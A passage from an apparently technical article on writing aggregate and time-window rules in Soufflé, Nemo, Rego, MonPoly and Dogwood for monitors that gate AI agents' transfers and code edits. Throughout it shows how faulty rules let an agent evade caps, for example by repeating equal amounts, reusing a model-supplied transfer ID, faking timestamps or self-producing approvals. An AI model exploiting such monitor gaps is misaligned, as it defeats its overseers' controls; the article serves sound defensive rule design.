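           hi = max p : { earlier(_, p) }, m > 2 * hi.
```

When A is pending there are no earlier transfers, so `hi` has no value and Soufflé cannot derive a denial. The first transfer in a run can be for any amount, including $50,000. The repair is a separate rule for that case, with a limit of its own:

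```
hasEarlier() :- earlier(_, _).
deny(x) :- pending(x), transfer(x, m, _), !hasEarlier(), m > 500.
```

The outer condition also determines which users can get a zero. `userTotal` takes its users from `by`, which lists only people who have made a request. If Cleo has made none, the rule derives no total for her. To derive `userTotal("cleo", 0)`, the rule needs a relation that lists every user in place of `by(_, u)`.

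### Finding out which request it was

A refusal is easier to understand if the message names the largest transfer. This rule looks as if it would find it:

```
largest(x, m) :- m = max p : { transfer(x, p, _) }.
```

Soufflé rejects it as a "witness problem". The variable `x` gets its value only inside the braces, and only the aggregate's result can be used outside them. Even `max` may not identify a single request, since several transfers can share the largest amount, as A and B do here. For a sum, no single request produces the result.

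The repair is to compute the maximum without naming the request, and then look for requests with that amount:

```
largest(x, m) :- transfer(x, m, _), m = max p : { transfer(_, p, _) }.
```

This derives both A and B. The underscore inside the braces is essential because with `x` in its place, each request would form its own group, and all four would be the largest in their groups.

The same error appears if the `userTotal` rule omits `by(_, u)`. Without it, `u` has a value only inside the braces, so `u` cannot appear in the conclusion. The error is helpful here because it shows that the rule has no group key.

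### Aggregates inside aggregates

An administrator might want to know the highest total that any user has reached. That is a maximum of sums, and Soufflé does not allow one aggregate inside another:

```
highest(h) :- h = max s : { by(_, u),
                            s = sum m : { by(x, u), transfer(x, m, _) } }.
```

The author has to give the inner result a name. `userTotal` already holds it, so the repair is short:

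```
highest(h) :- h = max s : { userTotal(_, s) }.
```

With Ana at 1,100 and Ben at 150, this gives 1,100. In this example, the ban on nesting adds a line of code without limiting what can be expressed, and it makes the two aggregates' separate layers visible. *Aggregations* documents that Scallop, another language based on Datalog, instead lets programmers nest aggregates as shorthand.

### FORGE's limit on unscanned edits

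Palumbo and colleagues used a sum in a policy for VS Code Copilot Chat, a coding agent that can edit files, run shell commands and push code to a shared repository. Their policy blocks every push until a security scan has passed all recent edits. On its own, that would let the agent write thousands of lines and scan them only at the end, when an early mistake is harder to trace and correct. A further rule therefore blocks new edits once more than 1,000 changed lines are waiting for a passing scan. In Soufflé's notation, with shorter names, it is:

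```
covered(e)      :- recentEdit(e), passedScan(s), dependsOn(s, e).
unscanned(e, n) :- editSize(e, n), !covered(e).
total(t)        :- t = sum n : { unscanned(_, n) }.
scanOverdue()   :- total(t), t > 1000.
deny(a)         :- isEdit(a), scanOverdue().
```

An edit is `covered` if a passing scan depends on it, meaning the edit came before the scan in FORGE's event graph, so a scan doesn't cover later edits. `unscanned` keeps the size `n` of each edit that isn't covered, and `total` adds up these sizes. If the total is above 1,000, `scanOverdue` holds and the last line denies any edit.

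| Relation | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `editSize`, `recentEdit`, `dependsOn`, `isEdit` | 0 | supplied as facts |
| `passedScan`, `covered` | 1 | plain conditions only |
| `unscanned` | 2 | negates `covered` |
| `total`, `scanOverdue`, `deny` | 3 | `total` sums `unscanned` |

No line sets the total back to zero. A passing scan does this indirectly, by adding earlier edits to `covered` and so removing them from `unscanned`. The count therefore runs from the last passing scan and not over the whole session. Suppose the agent makes edits with the same sizes as the four transfers, in lines instead of dollars:

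| Event | Lines | Total before it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 400 | 0 | allow |
| Edit 2 | 400 | 400 | allow |
| Edit 3 | 300 | 800 | allow |
| Edit 4 | 150 | 1,100 | refuse |
| Scan passes | | | |
| Edit 4 again | 150 | 0 | allow |

Edit 3 passes even though it takes the total over the limit, whereas the spending cap refuses transfer C, because the edit rule doesn't add the size of the pending edit. Palumbo and colleagues do not print the definition of the relation that holds the sizes, but they describe a block on further edits after the total has passed 1,000, which fits this reading. The unscanned total can therefore reach 1,000 plus the size of one edit, and that edit can be any size, so a 50,000-line edit made immediately after a scan would pass.

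The damage is limited because the push rule still applies, so those 50,000 lines can't leave the developer's machine without a scan. What the company loses is the early warning. If it wants a firm limit, the rule has to include the pending edit, here through a new relation `pendingSize` taken from the arguments of the call:

```
deny(a) :- isEdit(a), pendingSize(a, n), total(t), t + n > 1000.
```

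The drawback is that no edit above 1,000 lines can pass, even directly after a scan. To add a large generated file, a project would need an exception or a higher limit. Palumbo and colleagues say their own figure is a heuristic for demonstrations and that larger projects would have to tune it.

Another problem is that a failed scan can stop the agent from fixing what the scan found. In their push example, the scanner finds a security hole in a database query, the agent rewrites the query, and the next scan passes. If the agent had already written 1,100 unscanned lines, the failed scan would cover none of them, so the total would stay at 1,100 and the rule as printed would block the rewrite needed to pass the next scan. One fix is for the size limit to count edits as covered after any completed scan, pass or fail. The push rule can still require a pass.

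The printed policy counts a scan as passing if the letters "PASS" appear anywhere in the scanner's output, so a failed scan that quotes a line of code containing `DB_PASSWORD` would count as a pass and reset the total. Also, only an edit in `recentEdit` can become covered, but the sizes come from `editSize`, so an edit that appears only in `editSize` would stay in the total after any number of scans.

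### How long a decision takes

Palumbo and colleagues do not report a decision time for this rule. Their latency figures come from simulated airline customer service, on eight tasks that include bookings, changes and cancellations. With 32 agents, the median time was 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured in the agent's code. The latter also includes sending the request and handling the reply. In a separate test, they replayed 998 recorded requests against a fixed event graph, and the monitor made about 24,000 decisions a second.

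The printed airline rules check matters such as whether the customer has confirmed a booking, and none of them contains an aggregate. The figures show that Soufflé is fast enough to check ordinary rules before each action, but they don't measure its speed on sums over a long history. Any modern computer can add a few thousand numbers quickly. The slower part of the edit rule may be `covered`, which has to match scans with edits. With 100 passing scans and 1,000 edits, there are up to 100,000 pairs to consider.

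An engine could avoid much of this work by updating its previous results instead of starting again at each decision. Palumbo and colleagues suggest this for long sessions and name FlowLog as an engine that might make it worthwhile.

### The same cap in FlowLog, Nemo and Rego

FlowLog is a newer Datalog engine that Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FlowLog*, designed to combine speed with easier extension. FlowLog's *Language Overview* describes its language as compatible with Soufflé's, but its examples place aggregates in the conclusion:

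```
Total(sum(m))        :- Transfer(x, m, t).
UserTotal(u, sum(m)) :- By(x, u), Transfer(x, m, t).
Deny(x)              :- Pending(x), Total(s), s > 1000.
```

The other arguments of the conclusion form the group key, so `UserTotal` has one sum for each `u`. The aggregate has no braces or inner scope, so the accidental grouping that Soufflé permits can't happen. Adding `x` to the conclusion would still be an equivalent mistake, because it would give every request its own total.

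FlowLog's README lists two restrictions as work in progress. The aggregate must be the last argument, so `UserTotal(sum(m), u)` is invalid, and all rules for one relation must use the same aggregate. These restrictions may have eased, because *FlowLog* (2026), a later paper on the tool, points to newer documentation on extended semantics and incremental updates.

Nemo, a free engine from TU Dresden, also puts aggregates in the conclusion. It marks them with `#` and marks variables with a question mark:

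```
total(#sum(?m, ?x))         :- transfer(?x, ?m, ?t).
userTotal(?u, #sum(?m, ?x)) :- by(?x, ?u), transfer(?x, ?m, ?t).
deny(?x)                    :- pending(?x), total(?s), ?s > 1000.
```

Nemo adds only the first value in the parentheses, and the request `?x` keeps the two $400 transfers separate. Nemo currently supports one aggregate per rule, so its example computes an average with one rule for the sum, one for the count and one for the division. Like Soufflé, it rejects a program in which an aggregate is part of a loop.

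The two engines also differ in how they handle a badly recorded amount. Soufflé requires a declared type for every column, whereas Nemo accepts any kind of value anywhere and skips a calculation if a value has the wrong type. If a tool records an amount as the text "300", a Nemo rule that adds it to a total does not apply, with no visible error. If the rule was meant to deny a request, the request goes through.

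Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. According to Open Policy Agent's *policy language*, Rego was inspired by Datalog and extends it to structured documents such as JSON. Its aggregates are ordinary functions that take a collection, and Open Policy Agent lists `count`, `sum`, `min` and `max` among them. The cap for the user behind the pending request is:

```
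deny if {
    amounts := [t.amount | some t in input.transfers; t.user == input.user]
    sum(amounts) > 1000
}
```

The square brackets build a list of the amounts that meet the conditions after the bar. Without the condition on `t.user`, the rule covers all users together. Because `sum` is a function, an author can use it inside another list and take the maximum of the results. Soufflé forbids this nesting. But Rego's compiler rejects every recursive rule, with or without an aggregate, so a relation like `before` needs a built-in function that follows links in a graph.

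This rule requires the monitor to send the history with each query, as `input.transfers`. If a bug leaves that field out, the list is empty, the sum is 0 and the rule denies nothing. A separate rule should refuse any request that arrives without a history.

| | Soufflé | FlowLog | Nemo | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate written as | an expression, usually in a condition | part of the conclusion | part of the conclusion | a function call |
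| Group key | variables with a value outside the braces | other arguments of the conclusion | other variables in the conclusion | conditions in the list |
| Sum when a user has no transfers | 0, if an outer condition lists the user | no fact | no fact | 0 |
| Rejects | nested aggregates, variables taken out of the braces, loops through an aggregate | an aggregate before the last argument, mixed aggregates for one relation | two aggregates in one rule, loops through an aggregate | all recursion |

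The difference over users with no transfers can change a decision when somebody moves a rule to another engine. Suppose a policy keeps each user's earlier spending in `earlierTotal` and adds the pending amount when it decides:

```
deny(x) :- pending(x), by(x, u), transfer(x, m, _),
           earlierTotal(u, s), s + m > 1000.
```

In Soufflé, Ben's total is 0 before his first transfer, so the rule would block a first transfer of $50,000. In Nemo, Ben has no earlier total, so the rule does not apply and the transfer goes through. Krötzsch's remedy for Nemo is an extra rule that uses negation to derive a total of 0 for anyone without earlier transfers. Under the restrictions in FlowLog's README, that extra rule cannot share a relation with the sum, so whoever writes the rules would need one relation for the sums and another that combines them with the zeros.

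## Keeping equal amounts from being counted once

Transfers A and B are both for $400. A relation in Datalog is a set, so it holds each row only once, and A and B stay separate in `transfer` only because their identifiers and minutes differ. A rule that copies just the amounts into another relation loses that difference:

```
amount(m) :- transfer(_, m, _).
total(s)  :- s = sum m : { amount(m) }.
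```

When B arrives, the first rule derives `amount(400)` a second time, which adds nothing. The sum then covers distinct amounts instead of transfers:

| Request | Amount | Correct total | Sum of distinct amounts | Decision by the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $400 | $400 | allow |
| B | $400 | $800 | $400 | allow |
| C | $300 | $1,100 | $700 | allow |
| D | $150 | $1,250 | $850 | allow |

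The monitor releases all four transfers, and the agent sends $1,250 despite a $1,000 cap. No error appears, and the rule passes any test in which the amounts all differ. An agent that sent exactly $1,000 each time could continue forever, because the total computed by the rule would never rise above $1,000.

This treatment of relations is called set semantics. Under the alternative, multiset or bag semantics, a relation keeps every copy of a row, as SQL tables can. Multisets would fix the rule above, but they make a total depend on how many ways the rules can derive the same fact. A recursive rule over data with a loop can derive one fact endlessly. Bertossi, Gottlob and Pichler (2018), in *Datalog*, call duplicates "common and problematic". They translate Datalog with multisets into an extension of Datalog that works on sets, where the theory is better established. A few languages let the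 rule's author choose. Krötzsch writes one rule in the notations of eight systems, and only the version for Logica, which keeps duplicates by default, needs the extra word `distinct`.

### Carrying an identifier into the sum

The usual repair is to put something into the aggregate that differs between events. Clingo, a logic-programming system from the Potassco group in Potsdam, makes this easy to see because its sums run over a set of tuples. With all four transfers on record:

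```
wrong(S) :- S = #sum { M   : transfer(X, M, T) }.    % 850
right(S) :- S = #sum { M,X : transfer(X, M, T) }.    % 1250
```

Clingo adds only the first value in each tuple. The second value, here the request, distinguishes (400, A) from (400, B), so both amounts are added. Potassco's *how do sum aggregates work* (2017) gives an example in which two conditions supply the tuple (1, q) and the other tuples are (2, p) and (2, r). The sum is 5 because the repeated tuple counts once. The request has the same purpose in Nemo's `#sum(?m, ?x)`.

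Adding an identifier keeps equal amounts separate only if the identifier differs between events. *Scaling-Up Reasoning and Advanced Analytics on BigData* (Condie, Das and colleagues, 2018) pairs each quantity with a store. This keeps equal quantities from different stores separate, but two deliveries of five units to the same store would still merge. To sum over deliveries, the rule also needs to include the delivery number.

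Temporal logics, which describe when events happen relative to each other, can use an event's position in the log. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that checks logs against rules in such a logic. Their example limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days, and the sum runs over

```
withdraw(u,a) AND tp(i)
```

where `tp(i)` is true when `i` is the current position, which they call the time point. In their sample log Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and $6,000 on day 30. MonPoly reports a violation with a total of $12,000. Without `tp(i)` the two withdrawals would merge, and Alice would pass with $6,000.

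Log entries can have the same timestamp but different time points, as the sample log's two entries for day 20 do. One of these entries contains two $300 withdrawals, by Bob and by Dan, which share a time point but stay separate because the users differ. If Bob had withdrawn $300 twice within that entry, the two rows would be identical and MonPoly would keep only one. `tp(i)` wouldn't distinguish them, since both would have the same `i`. To count both, the log would need a transaction number or a separate entry for each event.

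Dogwood inherits this approach. According to InfoQ, its operators for past events are macros over a subset of the logic that MonPoly uses, and the variable `t: Timepoint` in AWS's budget rules serves the same purpose as `i`. Without it, the total at C would be $700.

AWS does not document whether two events can share a time point. Two requests are unlikely to, because AgentCore authorizes one request at a time in each session and, according to AWS, orders request events by a timestamp in nanoseconds. Responses enter the history when tools finish, and two parallel calls can finish at nearly the same moment. If a rule sums responses, it is therefore worth testing with two equal transfers that complete together.

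The natural identifier would be `requestId`, which AgentCore records with every event, but AWS does not list it among the fields a rule can use. Rules can use a tool argument such as `input.transferId`, but the model fills it in. If a rule told transfers apart by that argument alone, an agent could send $400 repeatedly under one ID and the total would stay at $400. An author who needs the argument for another reason should keep `tp(t)` beside it.

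### What Soufflé adds up

Rule engines differ on whether `sum` adds one value per row or one per distinct value. Soufflé stores relations as sets, but that doesn't determine which of these its `sum` does. cljdoc's *Aggregation* documents a Clojure rule engine whose sum adds only distinct values, so scores of 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5 add up to 13 instead of 14.

Soufflé's manual doesn't state whether a sum counts equal amounts once or separately, and its examples don't show which. One adds up the first 60 prime numbers from a single-column table, where no value can repeat. No value can repeat in the other valid sums either, so both readings give the same result in every case.

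Better evidence comes from *High Level AST Transformations*, a page of Soufflé's wiki about how the compiler rewrites rules. For some aggregates, the compiler first builds a helper relation from the conditions in the braces. In the wiki's general example, this relation has one column for the value being added and another for a free variable that the sum doesn't use. Two matches with the same value but different free variables stay in separate rows, which suggests that Soufflé adds the value once for each row.

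An underscore makes this less certain. In `sum m : { transfer(_, m, _) }` there is only one condition, and the rows of `transfer` contain the request whether or not the rule names it. Adding one amount per row gives 1,250. When the compiler builds a helper relation, though, an underscore supplies no variable name for a column. If the helper kept only `m`, A and B would merge inside it. The manual shows underscores with `count` and `min` but never with `sum`, so the safer course is to name the identifier. These three rules test the difference:

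```
one(s)   :- s = sum m : { transfer(_, m, _) }.
two(s)   :- s = sum m : { transfer(_, m, _), m > 100 }.
named(s) :- s = sum m : { transfer(x, m, t), m > 100 }.
```

On the full trace, each should give 1,250, and a result of 850 means A and B have merged. The compiler may treat other conditions differently, so an author should run the same check on the actual rule. The name must also be new to the rule, so that it doesn't become part of the group key.

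FORGE's limit on unscanned edits relies on the same behaviour. Its sum, `sum n : { unscanned(_, n) }`, has one condition, with an underscore in place of the edit. Suppose the agent makes edits of 400, 400 and 300 lines. A sum over rows gives 1,100, so the next edit has to wait for a scan. A sum over distinct sizes would give 700, and the agent could continue. With that sum, an agent whose edits never exceeded 44 lines could not reach the limit, since the whole numbers from 1 to 44 add up to only 990.

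The evidence favours the first reading, so FORGE's rule should count correctly as long as `e` in `unscanned(e, n)` identifies one edit. If `e` were a file name, two 400-line edits to the same file would merge into one before being summed. Also writing `unscanned(e, n)` inside the braces would remove the doubt about the underscore and has no drawback.

### Brackets and braces in Rego

In Rego the author decides between the two behaviours with a pair of brackets. When C is pending:

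```
sum([t.amount | some t in input.transfers])    # 1100
sum({t.amount | some t in input.transfers})    # 700
```

Square brackets build an array, which keeps repeated values, and braces build a set, which doesn't. Aggregate functions accept both. A helper rule such as `amounts contains t.amount if some t in input.transfers` also builds a set, even though it has no braces.

Open Policy Agent's *Assignment and Equality* says that `count` also accepts strings and returns the number of characters. If a tool normally reports deleted files as an array but reports a single file as a plain string, `count("notes.txt")` returns 9, and a rule that allows three deletions blocks the first deletion.

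### Counting one event several times

Keeping rows apart creates the opposite risk, which is that one event appears in several of them. Joins are a common cause. Suppose the cap covers only transfers by people who belong to a team, and Ana, who made all the requests, belongs to both sales and support:

```
total(s) :- s = sum m : { transfer(x, m, _), by(x, u), team(u, g) }.
```

Each transfer matches once for sales and once for support. With only A on record the total is already 800, and with B it is 1,600, so the monitor refuses a transfer that should have passed. The repair is to build a relation with one row per transfer first and add it up afterwards:

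```
counted(x, m) :- transfer(x, m, _), by(x, u), team(u, _).
total(s)      :- s = sum m : { counted(x, m) }.
```

Soufflé derives `counted("A", 400)` twice but keeps it once. Set semantics caused the original error with A and B, but here it correctly removes the duplicate because the row now contains the right identifier. Clingo's `M,X` has the same effect without the extra relation. In Rego, an author can build a set of identifier-amount pairs, then make an array of their amounts.

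Deriving the same fact in two ways is harmless for the same reason, but only if both ways produce the same row, which they often don't. If a purchasing tool pays by calling the transfer tool, one $300 purchase may appear as both purchase P7 and transfer T9, and a rule that adds purchases and transfers counts $600. The two records need a common order number, or the rule has to leave one of them out.

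A retry can also leave two rows. If the connection fails after request A, the agent's software may send it again a minute later:

```
transfer("A", 400, 0).
transfer("A", 400, 1).
```

`counted` drops the minute, so these rows merge. Merging retries is correct only if the bank uses the same identifier to reject repeated payments. If the bank treats the second request as a new payment, $800 leaves the account and the rule counts only half of it. If the logger assigns a new identifier to each attempt, the rows stay separate, and the rule may count one payment twice.

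Sometimes the rows for one event disagree, for example when a tool records an estimated price of $300 and then a final price of $310. Both rows have the same identifier, but they differ in the amount, so even `counted` keeps both and the total rises by $610. For a cap, a cautious repair is to take the largest amount for each event:

```
final(x, m) :- counted(x, _), m = max p : { counted(x, p) }.
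total(s)    :- s = sum m : { final(x, m) }.
```

Exporting AgentCore's history to another engine can also duplicate amounts if the export loses the distinction between requests and responses. If A has finished and B is pending, the exported rows are two requests and one response for $400 each, which add up to $1,200. Time points can't link A's request to its response because they occur at different times. `requestId` is meant to link them, and an exported log can use it even though a Dogwood rule can't.

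When a rule sets a cap, counting an event twice is usually less dangerous than missing one, because the monitor refuses too much and users complain. But if a rule requires a minimum number of events, a duplicate can let through an action that should have been refused.

### Counting people instead of approvals

A rule that requires approval by two managers should count each manager only once, however often that manager approves. The Dogwood `count` that AWS warns about can't do this. It includes the time point so that two $400 transfers are counted separately, which means two approvals by Ana are also counted separately.

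A distinct count needs the opposite treatment, which is to drop the event's identifier and keep the person. If `approval` records an event, the request it concerns and the person who approved, the rule in Soufflé is:

```
approver(x, p) :- approval(_, x, p), !by(x, p).
enough(x)      :- pending(x), c = count : { approver(x, _) }, c >= 2.
```

Two approvals by Ana become one row in `approver`. The negated condition excludes the requester, who could otherwise supply one of the two approvals. In an example of the same form from Condie and colleagues, a guest joins a party once three friends are attending. The count is over friends, so deriving one friend's attendance twice adds only one to the count.

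Dogwood's operator for this is `count_distinct_within`. AWS's overview of temporal policies in AgentCore mentions only `count` and `sum` as aggregations and refers readers to Dogwood's guide for the full syntax, so policy authors should check that AgentCore accepts `count_distinct_within`.

The rule's author also has to choose which values to count. In AWS's share-sale example, approval is a tool call, and `eventPrincipal` identifies whoever made it. If an agent working for Ana requests approval from two managers, both events may name Ana as the principal. A distinct count of principals would then be 1, and the rule would refuse a sale that both managers had approved. Counting approver IDs from the tool's output avoids this if the approval system verifies who responded. IDs from the tool's input are unsafe because the agent could invent a second manager.

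A distinct count also depends on consistent spelling. If the system records one manager as both `ana` and `Ana`, the count is two and the sale goes through. The approval system should supply a fixed account number, and the company has to ensure that no manager has two accounts.

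## Counting over a time window, since an event, or over the whole run

Most of the totals so far have covered the whole run, but a limit such as "at most three deletions an hour" needs a shorter span. Rule authors have four main choices:

- A whole-run count covers every event since the run or session began.
- A sliding window has a fixed length and ends at the moment of the decision. At 10:20, a one-hour window reaches back to 9:20.
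- A fixed calendar window begins and ends at set times, such as 10:00 and 11:00, and its count returns to zero at each boundary.
- A count since the last X starts again whenever a certain event occurs, such as a manager's approval. FORGE's limit on unscanned edits works this way, with a passing scan as the event.

With the same $1,000 cap, these spans give different decisions on the running trace. In the last row, a manager renews the budget at minute 5.

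| Span | Total at C | Total at D |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | $1,100, refuse | $1,250, refuse |
| Last nine minutes, including exactly nine | $1,100, refuse | $850, allow |
| Last nine minutes, excluding exactly nine | $700, allow | $850, allow |
| Fixed ten-minute windows starting at minute 0 | $1,100, refuse | $150, allow |
| Since the last approval | $300, allow | $450, allow |

The right span depends on whether the harm goes away with time. Money sent to a stranger stays lost after the window has passed. Under a cap of $1,000 in any nine minutes, an agent could send $1,000 about every nine minutes, or roughly $160,000 a day. A cap of three deletions an hour allows 504 in a week. Irreversible losses need a whole-run cap, set at the total loss the owner can tolerate.

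A server recovers from overload once the queries stop. If it can handle 100 queries a minute, a limit of 100 in any one-minute sliding window protects it for as long as the agent runs. A whole-run limit of 100 would also protect it, but would block a harmless agent after one busy minute. Counting since the last check suits harms that the check can clear, such as unreviewed code, and a calendar window suits budgets that people already keep by the day or month. A policy can also combine spans, such as an hourly limit to slow a runaway agent and a whole-run limit to cap the total loss.

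### Twice the limit around the hour

Suppose a rule with a fixed window allows three deletions per calendar hour. An agent deletes three files at 9:59 and three more at 10:00. Each hour has three deletions, so the monitor allows all six, although they happen within about a minute.

A fixed hourly limit of N permits up to 2N calls in a burst around the boundary between two hours. No 60-minute span can contain more than 2N, because it touches at most two calendar hours. A sliding 60-minute window permits only N. Over a whole day both allow 24N calls, so the difference matters only if a burst does harm.

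If a rule language has only fixed windows, a rule author can halve the limit to stay within it over any period of the same length. A cap of $500 per calendar hour guarantees that an agent spends no more than $1,000 in any 60 minutes, but it also limits an agent that spends steadily to $500 an hour.

Fixed windows have an advantage when a rule needs to detect that something didn't happen. Google Cloud's *YARA-L 2.0 windowing logic*, which documents a rule language for detecting security threats, calls them tumbling windows and recommends them for cases such as a missing heartbeat signal. Dogwood doesn't yet have windows tied to clock time, but InfoQ reports that they are on its roadmap.

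### An event exactly on the edge

When C arrives at minute 9, A is exactly nine minutes old. A closed window, written [0, 9], includes events of that age, so the total is $1,100 and the monitor refuses C. A half-open window, written [0, 9), excludes them, so the total is $700 and the monitor allows C. When D arrives a minute later, A is outside both windows, and the total is $850 with either window. That total includes C even if the monitor refused it, because refused attempts count here.

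"In the last nine minutes" leaves unclear whether an event exactly on the window's boundary counts, and software follows both conventions. Bytewax, a Python library for processing event streams, includes the closing time in a session window, which ends after a gap in activity, but excludes it from a sliding window. Mangle's *Temporal Reasoning* documents a Datalog-based language whose intervals include both ends, so the interval from midnight on January 1 to midnight on January 2 lasts 24 hours and one nanosecond. Two neighbouring days written this way both include the midnight between them, so a transfer at exactly that time would count toward both.

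The closed window is the more cautious choice for a cap, since it can only raise the total. How often the choice matters depends on how finely the log records time. AgentCore orders requests by timestamps in nanoseconds, so two requests will almost never be exactly five minutes apart. Such exact gaps are common in logs that record whole minutes or days, and in tests, because people tend to use round numbers when writing test traces.

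### The window in plain Datalog

Datalog can express a sliding window if each fact has a timestamp and the engine can subtract. In Soufflé, the nine-minute cap is:

```
recent(y, m)   :- pending(x), transfer(x, _, now),
                  transfer(y, m, t), now - t <= 9.
windowTotal(s) :- s = sum m : { recent(y, m) }.
deny(x)        :- pending(x), windowTotal(s), s > 1000.
```

The first rule looks up the time of the pending request and keeps every transfer that is at most nine minutes older. When C is pending, `now` is 9 and the three transfers are 9, 5 and 0 minutes old. All three count, so the total is 1,100. Replacing `<=` with `<` makes the window half-open, which excludes the 9-minute-old transfer and reduces the total to 700.

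For fixed ten-minute windows, the last condition of `recent` becomes `now / 10 = t / 10`, because Soufflé drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. A total since the last approval needs the order of events instead of their times:

```
stale(y)      :- approval(p), before(y, p).
current(y, m) :- transfer(y, m, _), !stale(y).
sinceTotal(s) :- s = sum m : { current(y, m) }.
```

A transfer becomes stale once any approval follows it. If an approval occurs between B and C, only C and D remain in `current`. The `next` facts used to derive `before` have to include approvals as well as transfers.

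These rules are short, but whoever writes them has to keep the timing details consistent. If the log switches from minutes to seconds, 9 has to become 540 in every rule that uses the window, and any 9 left unchanged would create a nine-second window that hardly limits anything. Timestamps in milliseconds don't fit in Soufflé's default 32-bit numbers. Palumbo and colleagues list temporal operators among possible extensions to FORGE because such operators would make rate limits "declarative without manual bookkeeping over timestamps".

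No operator can correct a false timestamp. If the agent's software could set the timestamps on its events, it could record a new transfer as an hour old, and the transfer would immediately fall outside the window. The monitor should therefore timestamp events with its own clock. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's repository contains a similar warning that timestamps must be trustworthy.

### Metric first-order temporal logic

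The operators that Palumbo and colleagues want come from metric first-order temporal logic, which MonPoly uses. The logic's operators refer to other moments (temporal) and measure the time between moments (metric), and its formulas have variables for things such as users and amounts (first-order).

Basin and colleagues express the limit of $10,000 per user in 30 days as a formula, shown here with longer variable names:

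```
(total <- SUM amt;user ONCE[0,30] (withdraw(user,amt) AND tp(pos)))
AND NOT total <= 10000
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `withdraw(user,amt)` | `user` withdraws the amount `amt` |
| `tp(pos)` | keeps equal withdrawals at different positions apart |
| `ONCE[0,30]` | the condition in parentheses held at some point from 0 to 30 days ago |
| `SUM amt;user` | add up the amounts, with a separate total for each user |
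| `total <-` | call the result `total` |
| `NOT total <= 10000` | the total is more than 10,000 |

The formula describes a violation of the policy that each user's total is at most 10,000 at every moment. MonPoly can't check the policy directly because it works by listing the values that make a formula true, and that list would be infinite. Any number that is not a user's total satisfies "if this is the user's total, it is at most 10,000". Only finitely many pairs of a user and a number violate the policy, so MonPoly searches for those.

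The written limit is that withdrawals must not exceed $10,000, and `NOT total <= 10000` matches it, since a total of exactly $10,000 causes no violation. Unlike the tool's file, the mathematical version in the same paper uses a half-open window, [0, 30), and seems to require a total strictly below $10,000. Both versions catch Alice's two $6,000 withdrawals, which are 20 days apart. If they were exactly 30 days apart, only the tool's file would catch them.

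Charlie, another user in the sample log, withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. His total is $11,000, but MonPoly reports nothing because the withdrawals are 40 days apart and don't fall in the same window. A whole-run cap of $10,000 would have stopped the second withdrawal.

The operator for "since the last X" is SINCE. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, define it precisely. The formula

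φ SINCE[a,b] ψ

is true now if ψ was true at some point between a and b time units ago and φ has been true at every later point, up to and including now. ONCE is the special case in which φ is always true. An interval need not start at zero. One of their examples forbids a door from opening if it also opened between two and five time units earlier.

Their tool, EnfPoly, can prevent violations by suppressing an event before it takes effect or by causing one, such as closing a door. MonPoly, by contrast, reports Alice's violation on day 30, when she already has the money. Hublet and colleagues show that a policy is enforceable only if the enforcer can always avoid a violation by suppressing or causing events. For example, a policy that nobody ever knocks on a door is unenforceable, because the enforcer can observe a knock but can't prevent it.

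Spending caps can have the same problem, because a monitor can block a transfer but not a fee that the bank adds afterwards. If fees count toward the $1,000, the cap on transfers has to be low enough to leave room for them.

EnfPoly's logic, defined by Hublet and colleagues, has no sums or counts, so it can't express the withdrawal limit the way MonPoly does. MonPoly supports both but only detects violations.

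### Reading Dogwood's count and sum

Dogwood combines aggregates with enforcement. This is the rate limit from AWS's documentation, with a shorter tool name:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint).
       where (formerly within 5m
         (AgentCore::Action::"transfer"::request{
            eventResource: resource } && tp(t)))) == n
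    && n > 3
};
```

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost pattern matches transfer requests and their positions, as in the $1,000 cap shown earlier. `formerly within 5m` corresponds to ONCE with a five-minute interval. `count for (t: Timepoint)` counts the different positions that match. The outer `exists (n: Long)` and `== n` name that number, and `n > 3` compares it with the limit. The first line applies the result to the pending transfer.

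The $1,000 cap has the same structure, with a second variable for the amount. Dogwood adds up the variable named directly after `sum`. InfoQ also describes shorter forms, `count_within` and `sum_within`, with a `bind` operator to name the result.

Neither rule has a grouping clause like MonPoly's `;user`. MonPoly computes every user's total at once, whereas Dogwood computes one total for the pending request. To limit transfers per recipient, a rule can add a condition such as `input.toAccount: context.input.toAccount` to its pattern, which keeps only earlier transfers to the same account.

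AWS also gives a rule for the limit "would exceed $50,000" in 12 hours. The rule tests `total > 50000`, which matches that wording. But the printed pattern omits `eventResource: resource`, which AgentCore requires, so anyone who copies the rule has to add it.

A cap written as a `forbid` rule holds no matter what other rules permit, because Dogwood allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. A cap written as "permit a transfer while the total is below the limit" doesn't stop a transfer that another rule permits. AWS's banking example has separate `permit` rules for trades, including one for the $60,000 cap and one that requires a share price less than 30 seconds old. If a bank puts them all into one policy engine, an agent that has exceeded the cap can look up a price and trade anyway, because the price rule permits it.

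### One approval, one transfer

Dogwood's `since within` follows the definition of SINCE. AWS uses it for an approval that is good for one transfer (`approve` here stands for whichever tool records the approval):

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"transfer"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"approve"::response{ eventResource: resource }
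};
```

The condition holds if an approval occurred in the last hour and no transfer has completed since, so a completed transfer makes it fail until the next approval. Because a transfer counts only once its response arrives, two transfers sent at the same time could both use one approval.

The author also has to check which events create the approval and which use it up. In AWS's banking example, trades of $25,000 or more need an approval, but any completed trade uses it up. If an advisor approves a $30,000 trade and the agent first completes one for $500, the monitor refuses the $30,000 trade. The approval also isn't tied to an amount or a stock, so the agent could use it for a $90,000 trade in a different stock. In the documentation's version, the "approval" is a balance lookup because the sample gateway has no approval tool. An agent could renew that approval at any time, so a real policy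 needs an event that the agent cannot produce by itself.

The same operator can restart a sum. This fragment would replace the sum in a spending cap:

```
(sum m for (m: Long), (t: Timepoint).
   where (!AgentCore::Action::"approve"::response{ eventResource: resource }
     since within 24h
       (AgentCore::Action::"transfer"::request{
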